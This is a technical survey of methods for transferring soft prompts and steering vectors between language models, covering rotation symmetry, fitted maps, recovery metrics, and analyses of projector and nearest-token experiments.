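# Transferring soft prompts and steering vectors between different language models

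## Soft prompts, steering vectors and what it means to transfer them

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible continuation. People mostly control such models by writing an instruction or a few worked examples, but they can also use soft prompts and steering vectors. A soft prompt is a short sequence of learned vectors placed among the vectors that represent the words of the input. A steering vector is a direction added to the model's internal state while it runs, for instance to make the model refuse more requests or write more cheerfully. Neither technique changes the model's weights, and both kinds of vector are developed using one particular model. Since 2021, researchers have tried to transfer them to other models.

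Researchers want to transfer soft prompts and steering vectors partly to save work. Su, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *On Transferability of Prompt Tuning for Natural Language Processing*, found that training a soft prompt took much longer than ordinary fine-tuning, and hoped to train prompts on a small model and use them on a large one. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, describe how researchers use labelled examples to find a steering vector in one model, then start again from scratch for the next. Transfer is also of theoretical interest, because if a prompt or vector made in one network works in another that was trained separately, the two networks must arrange something in the same way.

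### How a transformer holds text

The models discussed here are transformers. A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model then replaces each token with its row in an embedding table, which has one row of numbers for every token in the vocabulary. This row is the token's input embedding, and its length, d, is the model's width.

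A stack of layers then processes these vectors. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and a feed-forward part, which processes each position separately. Each part computes a vector and adds it to the vector already there. The running sum is called the residual stream, a description of transformers that goes back to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). A token's hidden state after a given layer is its input embedding plus everything that the attention and feed-forward parts have added so far. After the last layer, a single linear projection turns the hidden state into a score for each token in the vocabulary. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) calls this step the linear readout.

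### Two ways to control a model without words

Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, introduced the soft prompt in the form that later transfer work took up. An input x of n tokens becomes a table of n rows and d columns. They put p further rows, the prompt P, on top of it, and the frozen model processes the p + n rows as if all of them were tokens. Training looks for the prompt that makes the desired output y most likely:

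maximise p(y | P, x) over P, with the model's weights fixed.

Training passes the error at the output back through the whole network but changes only the numbers in P. For the largest model tested, an 11-billion-parameter version of Google's T5, a prompt of five vectors has 20,480 numbers. At that model size, prompt tuning matched full fine-tuning on SuperGLUE, a collection of eight English comprehension tasks.

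Each vector in an ordinary prompt must be a row of the embedding table, whereas a soft prompt can use any point in d-dimensional space. The training objective does not reward staying near a word's embedding, and the learned vectors mostly do not correspond to a readable instruction. Lester and colleagues found that when they initialized prompts with the names of the answer classes, those names were usually still the nearest tokens after training, but they could not otherwise interpret the prompts. Later work found many quite different soft prompts that perform the same task equally well.

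Steering vectors need no gradient training. The common recipe takes two sets of texts that differ in one respect, runs the model on both, and subtracts the average hidden states at a chosen layer:

v = (mean hidden state with the property) − (mean hidden state without it).

Averaging cancels out the topics of the individual texts and keeps what differs between the sets. To steer the model, one replaces its hidden state h with h + a·v during generation, where a sets the strength. Armstrong and colleagues computed such a vector for refusal from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, using the hidden state at the last token, taken from the middle layer in most of their models. When they added Llama-3.1-8B's own refusal vector at every token position, the model refused 99% of harmless requests.

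Like a soft prompt, a steering vector need not match a word. It is the difference between two averages of hidden states, taken at a layer where those states already mix information from the whole text. A soft prompt enters at the input, takes up its own positions, and influences the rest of the text through attention in every layer, while a steering vector enters at one layer and shifts the hidden states at existing positions. The term "control signal" covers both.

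### Why the numbers do not carry over

Some obstacles to transfer are simple differences in format. The T5 model above represents each token with 4,096 numbers, while Pythia-70m, a small research model, uses 512, so a vector from one can't be added directly to a vector from the other. Tokenizers differ too, so the rows of two embedding tables don't line up. Among the 40,000 most frequent English words, Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, found 13,369 lower-case dictionary words of more than three letters that all five of their model families keep as a single token. Hidden states also differ in scale. In the three models studied by Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, a typical hidden state has a norm of about 10 in Llama, 40 in Qwen and 40,000 in Gemma, so a vector large enough to overwhelm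 Llama's hidden states would barely change Gemma's.

Even if all of that matched, a deeper difficulty would remain, and a model with two numbers per hidden state is enough to show it.

Suppose the first coordinate of model A's hidden state represents refusal and the second represents positive sentiment. The hidden state (3, 2) then has a refusal score of 3 and a sentiment score of 2. Model B is model A with the hidden state rotated by 90 degrees, so that (x, y) in A becomes (−y, x) in B, and with the later weights rotated to match. For the same text, B's hidden state is (−2, 3). Its refusal score is the second coordinate, 3, and its sentiment score is the first coordinate with the sign reversed, 2. The two models produce identical output on every input.

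To steer A toward refusal, we add its refusal direction, (1, 0). This gives (4, 2), which raises the refusal score by one and leaves sentiment unchanged. Adding the same vector in B gives (−1, 3), which leaves refusal at 3 but lowers sentiment from 2 to 1. The right vector in B is (0, 1), which is A's direction after the same quarter turn. Adding it gives (−2, 4), with refusal at 4 and sentiment still at 2.

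The same trick works in real transformers. *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (2026) writes out the algebra. Rotating every hidden state h, written as a row, by Q and multiplying each weight matrix W that reads it by the reverse rotation Qᵀ leaves their product unchanged: (hQ)(QᵀW) = hW, because QQᵀ is the identity. Everything downstream therefore stays the same. The only possible obstacle is the normalisation step between the residual stream and those weights. *ARO* (2026) explains that the common variety, RMSNorm, does no harm because it commutes with rotation. RMSNorm divides a vector by its size, which rotation does not change. The same rotation has to be applied across the embedding table, every layer and the final readout.

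How freely the coordinates can be changed depends on that normalisation. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) considers an idealised residual stream without normalisation, where any invertible change of coordinates is allowed, including ones that stretch and shear. Two equivalent networks therefore need not share any coordinates, and we can expect at most that an affine map connects them. Murphy and Brostow show that normalisation restricts the allowed changes to rotations, reflections and an overall change of scale, once the scaling factors inside the normalisation step are folded into the neighbouring weights.

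Although the architecture doesn't favour any particular set of axes, training does to some degree. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) observed that individual coordinates of trained models have special significance. They tentatively attributed this to Adam, the usual optimisation algorithm, which rescales the update to each coordinate separately. But the special axes in one model need not be the same as those in another.

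In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) compared nine copies of Pythia-70m that had the same architecture and training text but different random starting points. McCann fitted the best rotation between pairs of copies and measured how far it was from no rotation at all. The distance averaged 31.99, compared with an expected 32.00 for a random rotation in 512 dimensions. The fitted rotations were also no closer to a simple relabelling of the axes than random rotations would be. McCann then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks hidden states into many separate features, on one copy and applied it to the others. In the inner layers, it did worse than always guessing the average. After a single fitted rotation, it explained between 85% and 99% of the variance.

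Steering vectors that McCann copied across without any rotation disturbed the other copies' predictions 1.8 to 10 times as much as those of the model they came from. This measure does not show which concept the vectors ended up pushing, but they clearly did not have their original effect. Rotation does not fully account for the differences even between these models, which are as alike as separately trained models can be. The correlation between when individual features were active in one copy and in another rose from near zero to only 0.25 to 0.44 after rotation.

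### Fitting a map between two models

We chose the quarter turn in the toy example, but for real models we have to estimate the map between their hidden states, usually by running both models on the same texts. For text i, let sᵢ be the hidden state in the source model, where the control signal was made, and tᵢ the hidden state in the target model, where we want to use it. We take both at the last token because every text has one, even if the two models tokenize the text differently.

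An affine map is a matrix M plus an offset b, and sends s to Ms + b. M has as many rows as the target is wide and as many columns as the source is wide, so unequal widths are no problem. The least-squares fit chooses M and b to

minimise Σᵢ ‖tᵢ − Msᵢ − b‖².

In two dimensions three texts settle the matter, provided their hidden states do not lie on one line. In 4,096 dimensions it takes at least 4,097 texts, and with fewer there are endlessly many matrices that fit perfectly and disagree about everything else. Ridge regression deals with this by charging a price for large entries:

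minimise Σᵢ ‖tᵢ − Msᵢ − b‖² + λ‖M‖²,

where ‖M‖² is the sum of the squared entries of M and λ sets the price. Sadeghi and Becker, for example, fitted their maps on 12,800 neutral texts and chose λ by trying the result on 3,200 more. Ridge has a side effect that matters later on. Along directions in which the texts hardly vary, the cheapest matrix is close to zero, and whatever part of a steering vector points that way gets lost.

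The orthogonal Procrustes map is stricter. It allows only a rotation or reflection Q, with no stretching:

minimise Σᵢ ‖(tᵢ − t̄) − Q(sᵢ − s̄)‖² over all Q with QᵀQ = I,

where s̄ and t̄ are the average hidden states. There is a direct solution. Form the matrix C = Σᵢ (tᵢ − t̄)(sᵢ − s̄)ᵀ, split it by singular value decomposition into C = UDVᵀ, and drop the middle factor, which holds the stretching: Q = UVᵀ. If the widths differ, Q can match up only as many dimensions as the narrower model has.

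A Procrustes map assumes that two models' spaces differ only by a rotation, so its success is stronger evidence of shared geometry than the success of a less restricted linear map. Murphy and Brostow compared it with ridge regression on directions that promote a given word, across 56 pairings of language models from different families. They measured how closely a transferred vector's side effects on about 2,500 other words matched those of the target model's own vector. In late layers, the rank correlation was 0.72 for the rotation and 0.78 for ridge regression, the best linear map, so the rotation achieved 92% of ridge's correlation. Most of the gap came from rescaling along separate axes, which a rotation cannot do.

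One piece of the affine map drops out when the thing to carry is a direction. Add v to a source hidden state s and compare where the map sends the two points:

(M(s + v) + b) − (Ms + b) = Mv.

The offset cancels because it is added to both the original state and the steered state. In the toy example, suppose B's hidden states are also shifted by (5, 5). The state (3, 2) in A now corresponds to (3, 8) in B, and the steered state (4, 2) corresponds to (3, 9). The difference is still (0, 1). The transferred steering vector is therefore Mv, usually rescaled to suit the size of the target's hidden states. (A probe, a direction used to read a concept off hidden states without changing them, follows a different rule.) By contrast, the vectors in a soft prompt represent points among the input embeddings, so a map that transfers them must also get the offset right.

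### Three kinds of transfer and how to score them

"Transfer" covers several procedures, and success with each is evidence of something very different. Direct reuse copies a soft prompt or steering vector into the target model unchanged. Su and colleagues ruled this out between the two models they mainly studied, RoBERTa-large and T5-XXL, because their embedding spaces differ. Mapped reuse first converts the prompt or vector for the target model, then uses it without further changes.

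The third procedure uses the signal as a starting point and continues training in the target model. It tolerates errors in the transfer best, because further training can correct almost any of them. Vu, Lester and colleagues, in *SPoT*, applied it across tasks within one model. Starting from a prompt trained on a mixture of eight other tasks raised a small T5 model's SuperGLUE score from 66.6 to 73.2. Starting from a prompt trained only on plain web text still raised the score to 67.7, so some of the benefit can come from training that isn't specific to any task. Lester and colleagues had also found that prompts initialized from class names beat prompts initialized from random numbers, except in the largest model, where the difference vanished. A gain can therefore be credited to the source model only if the transferred starting point beats good, simple alternatives.

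For a signal that goes in without further training, the natural yardstick is the one that the target could have had anyway. Call the vector brought over from the source the carried vector, and the one built in the target itself the native vector. Armstrong and colleagues define recovery as

R = (E_carried − E₀) / (E_native − E₀),

where E is the size of the effect and E₀ is its value with no steering. Say a model behaves as wanted on 40% of prompts by itself, on 70% with its native vector and on 55% with a carried one. Recovery is 15/30, or one half. Dividing 55 by 70 would have suggested 79%, most of it owed to what the model did unaided. Recovery can exceed 100%, if the carried vector beats the native one, and it can fall below zero.

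The ratio becomes meaningless when the native vector hardly works, and Armstrong and colleagues leave such targets out of their averages. It also depends on steering strength. At a high enough strength, a well-aimed and a poorly aimed vector may both reach the maximum effect, which gives a recovery of 100% for each. Armstrong and colleagues reduce this problem by comparing vectors at the lowest of five strengths at which the native vector makes the target refuse half of the harmless prompts, although in a few targets the native vector already causes 99% or 100% refusal at that strength. Sadeghi and Becker instead adjust the strength until each vector has the same side effect on unrelated sentences, so that no vector scores higher by disrupting the model more.

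Neither precaution shows that the direction mattered, because adding any vector can change a model's behavior. Sadeghi and Becker steered three models toward admitting ignorance on questions where their wrong answers were unstable. The models' own directions raised the share of abstentions by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points, while a random direction with the same side effect raised it by 7, 9 and 1 points.

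Experiments therefore need control directions, which are vectors of equal size that should have no particular effect. Armstrong and colleagues use a random direction, a random direction orthogonal to the native vector, and a random source direction sent through the same map. The orthogonal direction rules out accidental overlap with the native vector. The mapped random direction is needed because a map might send every input into a few directions to which the target is sensitive, and then any vector would seem to transfer. Murphy and Brostow add a map fitted on mismatched word pairs, which preserves the geometry of both models and removes only the correspondence between them.

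### Private codes or shared structure

On one view, soft prompts and steering vectors are specific to the model they were made for. Training fits a soft prompt to one frozen network without rewarding it for working in any other, and the result is mostly unreadable. Separately trained networks have no reason to use the same coordinates for their internal representations, and they may have little else in common. People who build these tools anew for each model are working from this assumption.

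On the other view, models share the same structure and differ only in the coordinates they use to represent it, so a simple map can translate between them. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), the best-known statement of this view, hypothesizes that networks trained on different data and for different purposes are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality". It gives three reasons: fewer representations can serve many tasks than can serve a few, larger models are more likely to find the best representation, and training favours simple solutions.

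Huh and colleagues define agreement between models without using coordinates. They compare kernels, which are tables of the inner products between a model's vectors for every pair of inputs. Rotating a model's vectors doesn't change its table. In the toy example, A's states (3, 2) and (1, 0) have inner product 3, and so do B's counterparts (−2, 3) and (0, 1). Conversely, if two models have the same table, a rotation maps one model's vectors onto the other's. They therefore expect the function that converts between aligned representations to be simple and easy to obtain. They cite model stitching, in which researchers join the front of one network to the back of another through a learned affine layer and the hybrid still performs well.

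The evidence for full convergence is limited. Huh and colleagues compared vision and language models by the share of nearest neighbours that two models have in common. Agreement grew with model quality but reached only 0.16 out of 1, and they left open whether the gap is noise or a real difference. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that several popular similarity scores rise with model size even when the models share no structure, because wide models score higher by chance and deep models offer more pairs of layers to choose the best from. After the scores were corrected using a chance baseline from shuffled input pairings, the apparent trend toward globally matching geometry largely disappeared. Inputs that were neighbours in one model still tended to be neighbours in the other, but this weaker, local similarity does not guarantee that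 one matrix can map directions between models across the whole space.

Two language models may well be closer to each other than a language model is to a vision model. Murphy and Brostow compared the directions that promote particular words in language models from different families. They used a kernel score corrected for chance, on which unrelated models should get 0 and perfectly matching ones 1. The score averaged 0.78 in late layers, and 0.002 when they shuffled the words. So the models share much of their geometry, at least for single words, but this doesn't show whether the same holds for refusal, truthfulness or a trained soft prompt. The Platonic hypothesis is about how models represent inputs, and a control signal must also have the same effects in later layers.

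The failure of direct reuse is the easiest result to get, but it is expected under both views and so cannot distinguish between them. In the quarter-turn example, A and B share everything and copying still fails. Success through a very flexible map is also weak evidence for sharing, especially if the map was fitted on the task in question. Even a linear map between two models of width 512 has 262,144 free entries, so fitting it on the task's own labels can amount to learning the vector from scratch in the target model.

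The strongest support for the shared view would come from a simple map, ideally a rotation, fitted on unlabeled text without using the signal. A vector transferred through this map should recover most of the native effect, while control directions recover almost none. The map should also work between model families, where common ancestry cannot explain the result. The private view would be supported if a transferred vector did no better than a random one, even though the native vector works and the map predicts the target's hidden states well on the relevant kind of text. This last condition is easy to overlook, but unless the map has been checked, low recovery could be due to either the map or the models. Sadeghi and Becker warn that their maps may account for part of the loss in their own transfers.

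## Learned projectors for soft prompts, 2021 to 2022

One early way to move a soft prompt into another model was to convert it with a small trained neural network called a projector. Su and colleagues trained prompts in RoBERTa-large, which represents each token with 1,024 numbers, and projected them into the much larger T5-XXL, which uses 4,096. They hoped that a projector trained on one task would work for many others without retraining.

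Su, Wang and colleagues published their study in July 2022. The first version, *On Transferability of Prompt Tuning for Natural Language Understanding*, dates from November 2021 and used smaller models. They moved prompts from BERT-base to RoBERTa-base, which has the same width, and from RoBERTa-base to RoBERTa-large. The first version also reports a full grid of results for prompts copied between tasks within one model, which helps in judging what the projectors did.

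The first version used 13 classification tasks, and the published one added question answering and summarisation tasks for a total of 17. The argument relies mostly on two groups of tasks, sentiment analysis and natural language inference. In sentiment analysis, the model decides whether a review or tweet is positive or negative. The datasets include IMDB and SST-2, which contain film reviews, and "laptop", which contains laptop reviews. In natural language inference, the model reads two texts and decides, for example, whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The datasets include MNLI, SNLI and QNLI.

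### The projector and its training

The projector has two layers. In the first version it takes the source prompt P and computes

Proj(P) = LayerNorm(W₂ tanh(W₁P + b₁) + b₂).

Training sets the matrices W₁ and W₂ and the offsets b₁ and b₂. The function tanh maps every number nonlinearly into the range from −1 to 1, so the projector can represent nonlinear mappings, which an affine map cannot. LayerNorm rescales the resulting vectors to a standard size.

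Su and colleagues trained this network with two different objectives. The first is distance matching. It requires a prompt Pˢ trained in the source model and a prompt Pᵗ trained in the target model for the same task, and it looks for the weights that

minimise ‖Proj(Pˢ) − Pᵗ‖.

The second objective, which they call task tuning, needs no target prompt. It puts the projected prompt into the frozen target model along with a labelled example x, and adjusts the projector so that the correct answer y becomes more likely:

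maximise p(y | Proj(Pˢ), x) over W₁, b₁, W₂ and b₂.

Task tuning backpropagates the error through the whole target model, as ordinary prompt tuning does, but updates the projector's weights instead of the prompt. It therefore needs labelled data and access to the target's internals for at least one task, and can save work only on later tasks.

### Transfer within a type of task

Distance matching worked only on the task used for training, while task tuning also worked on similar tasks. A projector trained on laptop reviews converted RoBERTa-large's prompt for SST-2, a task with two possible answers, into one that scored 89.3% with T5-XXL. The same projector failed on MNLI, scoring 32.4% against 31.8% for a random prompt. A projector trained on MNLI reached 88.2% on SNLI but stayed near chance on sentiment tasks.

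The smaller models gave similar results. When Su and colleagues trained a projector from BERT-base to RoBERTa-base on IMDB and laptop reviews together, it scored 82% on SST-2 and 78% on restaurant reviews, neither of which was in its training data. It did no better than a random prompt on any of the three inference tasks.

Su and colleagues also trained a projector without task data. RoBERTa-base and RoBERTa-large share a vocabulary, so each token's two embeddings served as a training pair. The projector scored 54% on SST-2 and 33% on MNLI, close to the random prompt's 50% and 33%. Su and colleagues concluded that soft prompts and token embeddings do not occupy the same space, even though the model receives both in the same input. In a later comparison, a projector fitted on vocabulary also did worse than relative coordinates. This failure counts against the idea that a single, easily found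 map can transfer everything. But it is weak evidence that soft prompts are meaningful only to the model they were trained on, because a flexible network fitted to token embeddings can behave erratically on vectors far from any token.

### Would a constant prompt do as well?

The 88.2% on SNLI is the most impressive result in the study, because the projector had no SNLI examples to learn from. The projector may have learned to translate inference prompts from RoBERTa to T5. But T5 might also do well on SNLI if the projector ignored its input and always produced the same good MNLI prompt, because prompts often work on similar tasks within one model. In that case, nothing about SNLI would have passed from RoBERTa to T5. Su and colleagues do not discuss this possibility, which is this report's analysis of their figures.

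Nothing in the training prevents the projector from ignoring its input. If W₂ is zero, its output depends only on b₂. A projector trained only on MNLI receives just that task's source prompt, and the loss depends only on the resulting output, so training the projector indirectly trains an MNLI prompt in the target model. The objective does not reward producing a different output for a different task's source prompt.

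If the projector handles a prompt's vectors one at a time, a strictly constant output would be a single vector repeated at every position, which may be too crude to work well. A weaker form of the objection still applies, in which the output varies from position to position but does not depend in any useful way on which task the source prompt was for.

If this is what happened, projected prompts should score about as well as the target model's own MNLI prompt copied to the other tasks. The first version includes this comparison for RoBERTa-base. All figures are accuracies in percent. Both projectors learned from MNLI only and received BERT-base's prompt for the task in each row.

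| Test task | RoBERTa's own prompt for the task | Random prompt | RoBERTa's MNLI prompt, copied | Projected, task tuning | Projected, distance matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 80.6 | 32.8 | 81 | 83.3 | 80.0 |
| SNLI | 88.5 | 33.3 | 77 | 80.0 | 33.3 |
| QNLI | 90.5 | 50.5 | 76 | 74.9 | 50.6 |
| SST-2 | 93.8 | 50.8 | 58 | 52.0 | 51.0 |
| IMDB | 89.9 | 50.6 | 57 | 50.9 | 55.6 |

On SNLI and QNLI, the task-tuned projector scored nearly the same as the copied MNLI prompt, three points higher on one and one point lower on the other. Both methods fell well short of the prompts that RoBERTa-base had learned for those tasks, and both were of little use on sentiment. These scores therefore show no detectable benefit from using BERT's SNLI and QNLI prompts.

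The projector trained on IMDB and laptop reviews does no better in this comparison. On each of the four sentiment tasks it was not trained on, one of RoBERTa's own two prompts for IMDB and laptop reviews, reused unchanged, scored higher than the projected prompt. On SST-2, for example, the laptop prompt scored 87% and the projected prompt 82%. On another set of film reviews, the IMDB prompt scored 82% and the projected prompt 73%.

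The failures across types of task also fit the objection. They don't seem to be caused by inference prompts steering the model toward "yes" and "no" when sentiment tasks need "positive" and "negative". Su and colleagues gave all tasks the same numbered answers and copied prompts between tasks within RoBERTa-base, and transfer between different types of task generally did not improve. An MNLI prompt seems to lack something that sentiment tasks need, so a projector that could only produce MNLI prompts would not supply it either.

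The last column of the table, however, shows that a two-layer projector trained on one task does not necessarily output the same prompt for every input. The distance-matched projector also learned from a single task, and it reproduced the MNLI prompt well enough to score 80.0% on MNLI. If it had output that prompt regardless of its input, it should have scored about 77% on SNLI, but it scored 33.3%. It must therefore have responded to its input and turned BERT's SNLI prompt into a useless one.

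Task tuning may have generalised to SNLI, when distance matching did not, because it found a conversion that holds for inference prompts in general. Alternatively, it may have made the projector's output less sensitive to the input, or found a prompt that still works when its numbers are disturbed. In either of these last two cases, the projector would still be supplying an MNLI prompt, and the SNLI prompt would contribute only noise. The accuracies alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

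One result from the larger pair of models does suggest that the input mattered. An MNLI projector from RoBERTa-base to RoBERTa-large scored 76% on SST-2 and 68% on IMDB, well above chance, whereas an MNLI prompt copied within RoBERTa-base scored only 58% and 57%. But these scores come from different target models. A fair comparison would need the scores of RoBERTa-large's own MNLI prompt on film reviews, which might be just as high.

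Feeding a sentiment prompt or random vectors into the MNLI projector and testing the output on SNLI would settle most of this. If accuracy stayed near 80%, the result did not depend on the SNLI prompt. Another test could project the MNLI, SNLI and IMDB prompts and check whether the outputs differ. Su and colleagues compared their projected prompts with random prompts and with prompts trained on the target model, but they report no test with the wrong prompt as the projector's input. The same doubt applies to their T5-XXL result, although the close match in the table comes from RoBERTa-base and might not hold in a much larger model.

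The doubt also matters in practice, because anyone who can task-tune a projector on MNLI has the labelled data and access needed to train an MNLI prompt directly in the target model. Reusing that prompt on SNLI takes fewer resources than tuning a projector, and in RoBERTa-base it worked about as well.

### Measuring prompts by the neurons they activate

Su and colleagues also tried to predict which prompts would transfer between tasks. They tested four measures that compare the numbers in two prompts. The most successful of these averaged the cosine similarities between every vector in one prompt and every vector in the other.

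They then compared the effects of two prompts inside the model. The feed-forward part of each layer contains intermediate units, or neurons, whose output is zero or positive. In the RoBERTa experiments, they fed the model a prompt with no sentence after it and looked at the position where the model would normally give its answer. They recorded a 1 for each neuron with a positive output and a 0 for the rest. The activated-neuron overlap of two prompts is the cosine similarity between their lists of ones and zeros. If each prompt activates four neurons and they have two in common, the overlap is 2/√(4 × 4), or 50%.

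In RoBERTa-base, two prompts trained for the same task from different random starts had an average overlap of 88%. The average was 58% for prompts for different tasks of the same type and 36% for prompts for tasks of different types. Overlap separated kinds of task most clearly in the upper layers, which fits earlier findings that these layers are more task-specific.

To test whether overlap predicts transfer, they ranked the other tasks' prompts twice for each target task, once by similarity to the target task's own prompt and once by accuracy when reused on the target task. When similarity was measured by overlap in the top three layers, the rank correlation between the two orderings, averaged over tasks, was 49.7% in RoBERTa-large and 36.9% in T5-XXL. The best embedding measure reached 44.7% and 33.5%. These correlations are for transfer between tasks within one model and do not directly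 measure transfer between models.

Su and colleagues inferred that what a prompt activates matters more than where it lies in embedding space, so they tried task tuning. But overlap's advantage over the embedding measure is small, and it depends on the choice of layers and the mix of tasks. With all layers of T5-XXL included, overlap reached only 32.0%, slightly below the embedding measure. In RoBERTa-large, overlap reached 71% on sentiment tasks, against 38% for the embedding measure, but only 46% on inference tasks, against 77%. Six of the 13 tasks were sentiment tasks. If the four types of task counted equally, the embedding measure would lead by about 44% to 40%.

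The correlation also fell as models grew, from 52.5% in the smallest T5 to 36.9% in T5-XXL. Su and colleagues suspected that large models have many redundant neurons, so two prompts can have the same effect by activating different neurons. To filter out the redundant neurons, they trained three prompts per task from different random starts and counted only the neurons that all three activated. The correlation in T5-XXL then rose to 46.3%.

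Overlap in activated neurons could not identify the projected prompts that worked. The sentiment projector's prompt for IMDB scored 88.2% in RoBERTa-base, nearly as good as the 89.9% of the prompt trained there. Yet the neurons the two prompts activated overlapped by only 38%, about the average for two unrelated tasks. The average across all nine projected prompts examined was 40%. Two prompts can therefore be nearly equally accurate without activating the same neurons.

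Su and colleagues again favour redundancy as the explanation. Training a prompt from scratch tends to lead to similar solutions, but other solutions evidently exist for the target model, and the projector found some of them. Successful transfer is therefore limited evidence of shared structure, because even a projected prompt that works perfectly may not resemble a prompt trained directly on the target model, either in its values or in the neurons it activates.

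### Projected prompts as a starting point

Su and colleagues also started training in the target model from projected prompts. In the published version, they report that this can speed up training significantly and improve the results, but in the first version's abstract they described this approach as not working well.

Its results for BERT-base to RoBERTa-base show why. With the projector trained on IMDB and laptop reviews, four of the six sentiment tasks converged faster than from a random start. The largest gain was on a small set of film reviews, which took 43% of the usual number of steps. The other three took between 82% and 97%. IMDB itself took 150%, and tweets took 231%. With the MNLI projector, the three inference tasks took 88% to 95% of the usual steps. Training on MNLI matched the accuracy of ordinary prompt tuning after 21% of the usual steps, but this figure leaves out the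 projector's earlier training on MNLI labels in the target model.

A projector trained on the wrong type of task could slow training and lower accuracy. Prompts for laptop reviews and tweets took almost four times as long to converge when they started from the MNLI projector's output. One of the ethical judgement tasks ended at 52% accuracy instead of 70%.

The size of the projected vectors also made a difference. Su and colleagues found that without the projector's LayerNorm step, projected prompts worked about as well when used unchanged, but training them further made almost no progress. Their similarity scores imply that, on sentiment tasks, the vectors were then tens of thousands of units away from those of the target model's own prompts, compared with about 35 units with LayerNorm. At a learning rate of 0.001, each training step would barely have changed such large vectors, which is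 probably part of why training stalled.

Starting from another task's prompt in the same model usually worked better than starting from a projected prompt. On restaurant reviews, RoBERTa-base converged in 29% of the usual training steps when it started from its own prompt for a similar task, compared with 97% when it started from the projected prompt. It matched the accuracy of ordinary training after 3% of the usual steps with the similar task's prompt and 37% with the projected one. For MNLI, the corresponding figures were 2% and 21%.

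## Why copied soft prompts fail, and transfer by relative position, 2022 to 2024

Su and colleagues ruled out copying soft prompts because their models' embedding spaces differed. In 2023 two groups tried it anyway between models of equal width. They used LAMA, a benchmark of facts, each with a subject, a relation and an object. Given the subject "Dante" and a prompt for the relation "place of birth", the model has to produce "Florence". Each of the 41 relations has its own prompt. The model chooses from its whole vocabulary, so a random soft prompt scores 0%.

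### Copying between models of equal width

Wu, Wu and Mou (2023), in *Zero-Shot Continuous Prompt Transfer*, copied prompts between BERT-base and RoBERTa-base, which both represent a token with 768 numbers. Accuracy was 0.11% in one direction and 0.12% in the other, although the models scored 51% and 46% with their own prompts. Between the large versions of the two models, accuracy was 6.3% from BERT to RoBERTa and 0.5% the other way.

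Rakotonirina, Dessì and colleagues (2023), in *Can Discrete Information Extraction Prompts Generalize Across Language Models?*, ran the same test on seven models of this width. BERT-base and RoBERTa-base scored 0.6% and 2.3% with each other's prompts, and no two separately trained models scored above 5%. Prompts transferred better between models related by distillation, in which a small student model learns to imitate a larger teacher. RoBERTa-base and its student DistilRoBERTa both scored about 40% with each other's prompts, not far below the roughly 45% they scored with their own. BERT-base and its student DistilBERT scored 34% and 12%.

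Rakotonirina and colleagues think the students did well because their embedding tables began as copies of their teachers' tables. That fits the quarter-turn example, since a student that starts with its teacher's embeddings also starts with the teacher's axes. Learning to imitate the teacher may also have helped, and the experiment does not separate the two causes.

### Replacing each vector with the nearest word

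One can also convert the soft prompt to text, by replacing each vector with the token whose embedding is nearest, and give that text to the target model. Rakotonirina and colleagues found that the text performs poorly even in the original model. In BERT-base, replacing the soft prompts with their nearest tokens lowered the score from 48.26% to 1.21%. Prompts for several different relations had the same nearest tokens.

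Wu and colleagues got a milder result from the same procedure, 12.9% in BERT-base. The two groups may have trained the prompts or measured distance differently. The words from BERT-base then scored between 10.8% and 12.0% in five other models, so changing the model added little to the loss from converting the prompts to words.

The word nearest to a trained vector often shows only which word training started from. When Rakotonirina and colleagues started from real words instead of random numbers, the nearest words after training were always the starting ones. In *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained prompts of 256 vectors in six recent models, and 84% to 100% of the vectors kept their starting token as the nearest word. In five of the six models, the vectors had still moved far from that token, to a median cosine similarity of 0.25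 to 0.34. The starting token can remain the nearest because most directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles to each other, so a cosine similarity of 0.3 can still be higher than that of any other word.

One of these prompts made a 20-billion-parameter model check its intermediate results in mathematics, as a more heavily trained version of the model did. The prompt closed 87% of the gap between the two models' next-token probabilities, while written instructions to check the work closed at most 2%.

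Patel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts*, suggest two reasons why nearest words work so badly. Tokens are sparse in the embedding space, so the nearest one is usually far away. The model also saw only real tokens in training, so its behaviour at the points between them is unconstrained. However, in *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026), which concerns models that handle both images and text, replacing trained vectors with their nearest text tokens preserved most of the improvement.

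### Prompt waywardness

If a soft prompt's nearest words do form a sensible sentence, one might expect the sentence to describe the task. Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, showed that it need not. They chose a text first, then looked for a prompt that stayed close to it and still solved an unrelated task. Their objective adds a penalty to the usual training loss:

minimise (task loss of P) + γ · ‖P − E‖² / L,

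where E holds the embeddings of the chosen text, L is its length in tokens, and γ sets how strongly the prompt is held near the text.

The experiments used GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters), five classification tasks and 62 texts, of which 32 were instructions for other tasks and 30 were random sentences from a large text collection. On four of the tasks, the prompts' nearest words overlapped with the chosen text by at least 94% on average, and accuracy fell by at most 2% relative to prompts trained without the penalty. On the fifth, a question-sorting task, the overlap was 86% and accuracy fell by 2.3%. With one prompt, the model sorted news stories by topic with 89% accuracy, although the prompt's nearest words were an instruction to draw a conclusion from two given facts. With another, whose nearest words were a line of computer code, it rated film reviews on a five-point scale.

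Soft prompts held near a correct description of the task lost 1.6% of their accuracy on average, about the same as those held near irrelevant text.

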